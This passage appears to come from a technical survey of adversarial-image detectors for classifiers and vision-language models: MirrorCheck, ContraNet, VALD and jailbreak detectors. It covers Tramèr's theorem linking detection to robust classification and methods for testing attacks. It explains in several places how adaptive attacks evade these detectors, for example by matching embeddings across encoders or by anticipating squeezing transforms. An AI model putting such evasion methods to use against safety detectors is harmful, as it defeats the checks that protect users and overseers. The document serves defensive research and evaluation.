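The fix matters more if the detector uses a shrunken copy of the image while the classifier uses the full-size one. An attacker could perturb a large picture of a car so that the classifier labels it a horse, and also hide a horse in the pixels that remain after shrinking. ContraNet would then compare two images of horses and accept the input.

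Changing the object itself also leaves no contradiction between the image and its label. If someone covers a truck-ban sign with a printed "80", the label "speed limit 80 km/h" matches what the sign now shows. This could be as dangerous to a driver as an adversarial example, though it isn't one in the usual sense.

Damaged photographs cause the opposite problem, because the comparison can fail even when the label is right. A generator trained on ordinary pictures may not reproduce fog or motion blur, and the non-adversarial images that ContraNet wrongly rejected were often damaged. A threshold that gives 5% false positives on ordinary test images could give a much higher rate for a camera in bad weather.

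### MirrorCheck

A vision-language model takes an image, often with a question, and replies in text. It has no fixed list of labels, so a generator like ContraNet's has no class to work from. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use the model's caption instead:

1. The vision-language model F describes the image x in a caption, F(x).
2. A text-to-image model G, usually Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the caption.
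3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into embeddings, lists of numbers that describe their content.
4. MirrorCheck rejects the image if the embeddings are too different.

With N encoders, I₁ to I_N, the score is the average cosine similarity:

score(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ cos( Iⱼ(x), Iⱼ(G(F(x))) ), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A low score suggests an attack. If an attacker has made the model describe a photograph of a dog as "a red bus in the rain", the regenerated image should show a bus. The method uses existing models and needs no training.

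Comparing the caption directly with the image would avoid the computation needed to generate a picture. Fares and colleagues decided against this because models that match images with text often miss word order, positions and verbs. Generating a picture may not fully solve that problem, since Stable Diffusion also relies on a text encoder from CLIP, which is one of these models.

A caption also leaves out much more than ContraNet's encoder does. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so even a perfect caption can produce a very different picture. With captions from the BLIP model and similarity measured using one of CLIP's image encoders, clean images averaged 0.70 and attacked ones 0.40. But the lowest clean image scored 0.16 and the highest attacked image 0.82, so no threshold could separate them completely.

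### Comparison with squeezing and reconstruction

Fares and colleagues tested five vision-language models, using 100 random ImageNet photographs in each experiment. They paired each photograph with a random target caption and attacked it in two ways. The transfer attack alters the photograph so that its embedding resembles that of a picture generated from the target caption. The query attack starts from the transfer attack's image and refines it by repeatedly checking the victim model's outputs.

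They also adapted three older defences. Feature squeezing compared captions before and after squeezing, and MagNet used reconstruction error. PuVAE rebuilds an image under different class labels with a variational autoencoder and looks for the closest match. The table gives the share of clean and attacked images that each method classified correctly. MirrorCheck used five CLIP encoders.

| Model and attack | MirrorCheck | Feature squeezing | MagNet | PuVAE |
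|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transfer | 92% | 56% | 74% | 51% |
| UniDiffuser, query | 97% | 65% | 85% | 70% |
| BLIP, transfer | 89% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| BLIP, query | 81% | 57% | 65% | 80% |
| BLIP-2, transfer | 90% | 61% | 73% | 52% |
| BLIP-2, query | 89% | 61% | 85% | 72% |
| Img2Prompt, transfer | 74% | 51% | 56% | 50% |
| Img2Prompt, query | 68% | not given | 65% | 78% |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer | 64% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

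MirrorCheck was best in eight of the nine cases, though it did only moderately well on Img2Prompt and MiniGPT-4. Random target captions make the task fairly easy, because they usually describe a completely different scene. An attacker who changed only the number on a sign or the colour of a traffic light would leave most of the generated picture the same.

A later version of the paper also reports false positive rates, which ranged from about 10% to 22% with all five encoders, well above the usual 5%. For transfer attacks on BLIP-2, the true positive rate was 89.1% and the false positive rate was 11.1%. At those rates, if one image in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 126 would be real.

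Fares and colleagues report that performance improves as the share of clean images rises to 99.9%, but this doesn't resolve the problem. Accuracy can rise just because clean images are easier to classify correctly, and the AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with another image generator, ControlNet, raised accuracy on Img2Prompt to 93% for transfer attacks. That result is doubtful because the average similarities listed for clean images are the same for every encoder with both generators. Two different generators are unlikely to match to three decimal places.

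MirrorCheck also works with ordinary classifiers. It was 81% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet, compared with 55% and 44% for feature squeezing. But the ImageNet results that Xu and colleagues reported for feature squeezing imply about 89% accuracy on an evenly mixed test set, so its low score here may come from a different attack or a poorly tuned threshold.

### Attacks on the embeddings

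One result in the ordinary tests points to MirrorCheck's main weakness. When it used only the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 to protect UniDiffuser, it classified 39% of images correctly under the transfer attack, which is worse than guessing. The average similarity was 0.80 for attacked images and 0.75 for clean ones.

Fares and colleagues explain that the attack had been built with the same encoder. The transfer attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

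d( I(x′), I(G(t\*)) )

where t\* is the target caption and d measures the distance between embeddings. If the attack works, the model's caption is close to t\*, so MirrorCheck compares almost the same two embeddings that the attack has just brought together. An attacker can therefore beat that encoder without knowing that MirrorCheck exists. Using several encoders helps because the attack may not transfer to all of them.

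Gradients cannot pass through the caption because words are discrete. To build an adaptive attack, Fares and colleagues trained a small adapter network that converts the victim model's internal text features directly into input for an image generator. The attack lowers both the distance above and the average mismatch between the image and the picture generated through the adapter.

They also tested a defence that adds random noise to the encoders' weights before each use. The table gives detection accuracy. An attacker who lacked one encoder used a substitute from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

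| Encoders in MirrorCheck | Attacker knows all | Attacker knows all but one | Attacker knows all, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

More encoders seem to help, and so does noise when there are at least two encoders. But every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test used only about 20 images, so a difference of ten points would be two images.

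The attack was probably not the strongest either. An attacker who has chosen a target caption can generate pictures from it in advance and match their embeddings under every encoder at once, without an adapter. The plain transfer attack, which does this for one encoder, cut accuracy to 39%, while the adaptive attack on a single known encoder left it at 55%.

Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker has conflicting goals, because the caption must change a lot while the picture generated from it must still match the image. This is close to the self-defeat argument for ContraNet and has the same weakness, because MirrorCheck also judges the match with neural networks that an attacker can fool. The adaptive attacks did produce captions further from the target, with an average text similarity of 0.60 to 0.67 compared with 0.73 for the transfer attack, so evading the detector made the attack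 somewhat less effective.

### Later detectors that don't generate an image

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reuses the idea behind feature squeezing. It makes ten altered copies of the image using cropping, pixel masking, blurring and JPEG compression. If the copies' embeddings stay close to the original's, it accepts the image. Otherwise, the vision-language model captions the original and all ten copies, and VALD checks whether the captions agree. If they don't, a larger language model writes a new caption from the details that most of the captions share.

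The detector caught 91.2% to 99.9% of attacks on three small vision-language models, with false positive rates of 4% to 7%. One of the attacks was the same kind of transfer attack that Fares and colleagues used. The victim models were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that squeezing can work much better on captions than it did in the MirrorCheck tests, where its accuracy was 51% to 65%.

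It is also fast on clean images. Captioning takes 1.8 seconds without a defence and 1.9 seconds when the image passes the first check, although the full process takes 22.9 seconds. MirrorCheck runs 50 steps of image generation for every input.

However, an attacker can prepare for the alterations. M-Attack, one of the attacks, uses cropping while building the perturbation, and a version of the defence that used only crops gave no protection against it. Mixing four kinds of alteration restored most of the caption quality. A stronger attacker could include all four when building the perturbation, as He and colleagues did with the squeezers in their attack on feature squeezing.

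Other detectors look for unusual patterns inside the model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, extract one direction from the model's internal activations that separates attacked images from clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with many general text prompts and examine the whole pattern of similarities. If s lists the similarities for one group of prompts, and s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance for clean images, one of their measures is

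R(x) = (s − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s̄)

R rises as the pattern becomes less typical of clean images. A small network combines R with other measures, including how much the similarities change when the image changes slightly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train this network on attacked images and report that it remains useful, though less accurate, against attacks not included in its training.

### MirrorCheck and jailbreaks

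Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested MirrorCheck on jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Two of the five attacks, VAJM and UMK, perturb the image, and the other three manipulate the prompt. The table gives MirrorCheck's AUC.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
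|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| UMK | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| MML | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| JOOD | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| HADES | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Apart from VAJM on LLaVA, most of these results are close to chance or worse. They are consistent with MirrorCheck's results on false captions, because a jailbreak needn't make the model misdescribe anything. A reply that explains how to break into a database isn't a description of the image, so a picture generated from it is little help in detecting whether someone attacked the model.

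Liang and colleagues' detector applies MagNet's idea to the model's activations. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates from the activations how unsafe the input is. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs then reconstructs the list of estimates, and a large reconstruction error indicates an attack. The detector's AUC was at least 0.9997 in all 15 cases. However, Liang and colleagues say the jailbreaks mainly optimised the model's final output and left traces in earlier layers. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to remove those traces.

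## What robust detection would imply for robust classification

Detecting adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector can reject slightly altered photographs of a car, while a robust classifier has to label every one of them "car". Tramèr (2022) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing that a detector that works against changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that resists changes of size ε/2, though this classifier would be far too slow to run.

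The theorem helps researchers judge claims about detectors, because they know much more about what robust classifiers can achieve. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known, the results are probably wrong.

### The reduction and its converse

Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x, whose correct label is y, if it meets two conditions:

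- It accepts x and labels it y.
- It labels every image within a distance ε of x as y or rejects it.

Robust accuracy in this strict sense is the share of clean images that meet both conditions. The robust accuracy reported for ContraNet counts only failed attacks, so it does not include the first condition.

The slow classifier labels an image x̂, which may have been attacked, as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
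2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. For any image x′ that the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

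d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system accepted x′, which is within ε of x, so it must have labelled x′ as y. The slow classifier therefore gives the correct label.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver gets a string such as 010, which isn't a valid codeword, and knows that something went wrong. The receiver can then choose the closest codeword, which recovers the message if one bit flipped but not if two did.

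Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label from x̂. Suppose x̂ is an attacked image within ε of a clean image x, and it passes this test with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x. This detector rejects many clean images, since it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

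Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that an accurate classifier can't exceed some level of robust accuracy at distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy then can't exceed that level at 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

### Why the classifier's slowness doesn't settle the matter

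With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so the search could cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search would be quicker but might miss the images the detector accepts. If it found an accepted image with a wrong label, that image would be a successful attack on the detector.

Tramèr argues that the construction is informative even though nobody can run the resulting classifier, because it needs no extra training data, and robust classifiers seemed to be limited by data rather than computation. Earlier work had proved that, for a simple artificial task, robust classification takes more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty was generalising to new ones. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels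 an image, which is presumably less useful than unlimited computation during training.

Later work weakens this argument somewhat. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on up to 500 million images, nearly all of them synthetic. Robust accuracy improved with larger models, more images and better image generators. The generators were themselves trained on CIFAR-10, so computation partly replaced new data.

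But these gains took a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited training images. It would still be surprising if a simple detector, trained on the usual 50,000 images, contained a much better classifier that a long search alone could extract.

### The check on 14 published detectors

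Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors. Where a paper reported only error rates, he used

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

This estimate is cautious because it counts twice any image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects. He then compared the result with the best robust classifier known at half the perturbation budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a better classifier than any then available.

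The 14 detectors included feature squeezing and the classifier that Grosse and colleagues trained with an extra class for adversarial images. The table shows these two and four others, which are named after their lead inventors, Miller, Raghuram, Li and Roth. MagNet, the capsule networks and ContraNet were not among the 14.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier known at half the budget |
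|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Li | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The 67% figure for feature squeezing is doubtful. Xu and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 8.3% on ImageNet and missed 14.1% of attacks, which leaves 77.6% before counting the classifier's own errors. Getting from there to 67% requires a classifier error of about 11%, but they used a MobileNet, a type of network whose top prediction is wrong for roughly 30% of ImageNet photographs. An error of 30% would lower the estimate to about 48%, and feature squeezing would pass the check. Tramèr may have counted an image as correctly classified if its label was among the classifier's top five predictions.

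Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Raghuram's detector was tested against an adaptive attack, but the check showed that the attack was weak. On MNIST, the attack's L2 budget of 8.9 was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so a competent attacker could have replaced the digit with that one.

Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors. Carlini and Wagner bypassed Grosse's and at least two others in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues broke four more in 2020, including Li's and Roth's. Roth's detector passes Tramèr's check even though it was broken, so a plausible claim of robustness can still be false.

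Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proved, give some support to the idea that robust detection is only about twice as easy as robust classification. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Applying the check to ContraNet

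ContraNet's results against attackers unaware of the detector would have failed the check if they had been treated as evidence of robustness to all attacks. At 8/255, PGD attacks succeeded on 9.4% of images. The classifier mislabelled 4.5% of clean images, and the detector could reject another 5%. Together, these figures would imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly above the 79% that Tramèr cites as the best for a classifier trained without outside data. Doubting the results would have been justified, because ContraNet's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 38.1% under an adaptive attack.

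The version with an adversarially trained classifier is harder to judge. Its robust accuracy was 89.8% under an adaptive attack at 8/255, but its classifier labelled only 85.3% of clean images correctly. If none of the errors overlap, the implied classifier has a robust accuracy at 4/255 of

100 − 14.7 (mislabelled) − 5 (rejected) − 10.2 (successful attacks) = 70.1%

If they overlap as much as possible, the figure is 85.3%, since the system can't be robust on a clean image it mislabels. The range of 70% to 85% includes the 79% record, so we can't tell from this check whether ContraNet's claim implied a breakthrough.

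The record has risen since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveys the public ranking RobustBench, lists 75.28% at 8/255 as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% on clean images. The classifier uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that makes a trained network more robust by simplifying its internal features. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71%, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97%, with 95.76% on clean images.

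RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, so their accuracy at 4/255 has to be estimated. The classifier Tramèr used lost accuracy faster as the budget grew, from 85% at 2/255 to 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. If the current record holder follows the same pattern, its accuracy at 4/255 is at least halfway between its 75.3% at 8/255 and its 93.6% on unperturbed images, or about 84%. ContraNet's claim therefore implies little or nothing beyond what classifiers can now do.

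By the same reasoning, little of that claim may depend on ContraNet. Its adversarially trained classifier scored 57.1% on its own under AutoAttack at 8/255, which suggests at least 71% at 4/255. By the converse theorem, this classifier alone would yield a slow detector with a strict robust accuracy of at least 71% at 8/255, compared with 70% at the low end of ContraNet's range.

The check gives a much clearer result for RADAR, the adversarially trained detector that reportedly stopped about 99% of adaptive attacks at 16/255. Even if the system mislabelled 5% of clean images and rejected another 5%, that detection rate would imply a classifier with about 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly 14 points above the current record. A weak attack is a likelier explanation for the reported rate than a major, unnoticed advance in robust classification.

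### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier. If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would have been 90.5%.

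The people shown the 2,629 images judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those 727, most people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had added something that looked like the wrong class. This supports the idea behind self-defeat better than the pictures in the ContraNet paper do, since the attack used the usual budget of 8/255. But the images that misled most people made up only about 3% of the whole test set, and the attack had targeted an exceptionally robust classifier. They can't explain why 62% of adaptive attacks got past ContraNet when it was used with an ordinary classifier.

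### Testing the attack

A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. If an attack succeeds on 10.2% of images, robust accuracy is at most 89.8%, and a better attack could lower that bound. The theorem depends on the true robust accuracy, so the evidence for any classifier it implies is only as strong as the attack used to test the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences and found that many of the inventors had copied their adaptive attacks from earlier papers without thinking enough about the new defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler. They included the whole defence in the gradient calculation where possible, but focused on the one or two components that mattered most, as the best attack on ContraNet did.

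They also recommend choosing a loss that measures whether the attack succeeds. With some published losses, even a perfect optimiser could have failed to produce a working attack. When attacking a detector, it often helps to pick a real image of another class and make the attacked image's internal features match that image's. Against ContraNet, an attacker could try to alter a photograph of a car so that its features match those of a horse photograph the detector accepts.

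If gradients are unreliable, an attack that doesn't use them may do better. *Auto-ART* (2026) automatically checks for signs of misleading gradients before it runs the main attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that adversarial training against a weak attack gives little protection against stronger ones, which is a particular concern for RADAR.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example near one clean image at a time and check whether the attack finds it:

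1. Make 999 random variations of the image that stay inside the budget, and usually one that uses all of it.
2. Keep the defended network, but replace its last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train this layer to put the clean image and the 999 variations in one class and the remaining variation in the other.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network. It should find an image in the second class, since at least one exists within the budget.

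An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It should also do much better than random guessing, because otherwise the test is too easy to be informative.

When a defense includes a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image is one that the detector accepts. If the detector rarely rejects anything, an attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a rejected image.

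The test exposed serious mistakes in earlier evaluations. For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to an error in the evaluation code. After they fixed it and ran the attack for more steps, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less. Another defence, ML-LOO, is a detector that examines how much each part of an image contributes to the label. It had been tested with an attack that was not designed to evade it. An adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

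Passing the test doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. One attack passed even though it was incorrectly aimed away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. On images the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake.

ContraNet would need a modified version of the test. It rejects most images with a wrong label, so random sampling might not find an acceptable image to plant, and even an attack that ignored the detector could pass the inverted version. But ContraNet's results against adaptive attacks provide a similar test. Orthogonal-PGD found successful attacks on about 62% of images within 8/255, while the adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, with no stated limit on its changes, succeeded on at most 45%. If both tests used the same images, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed existing adversarial examples for at least 17% of them.
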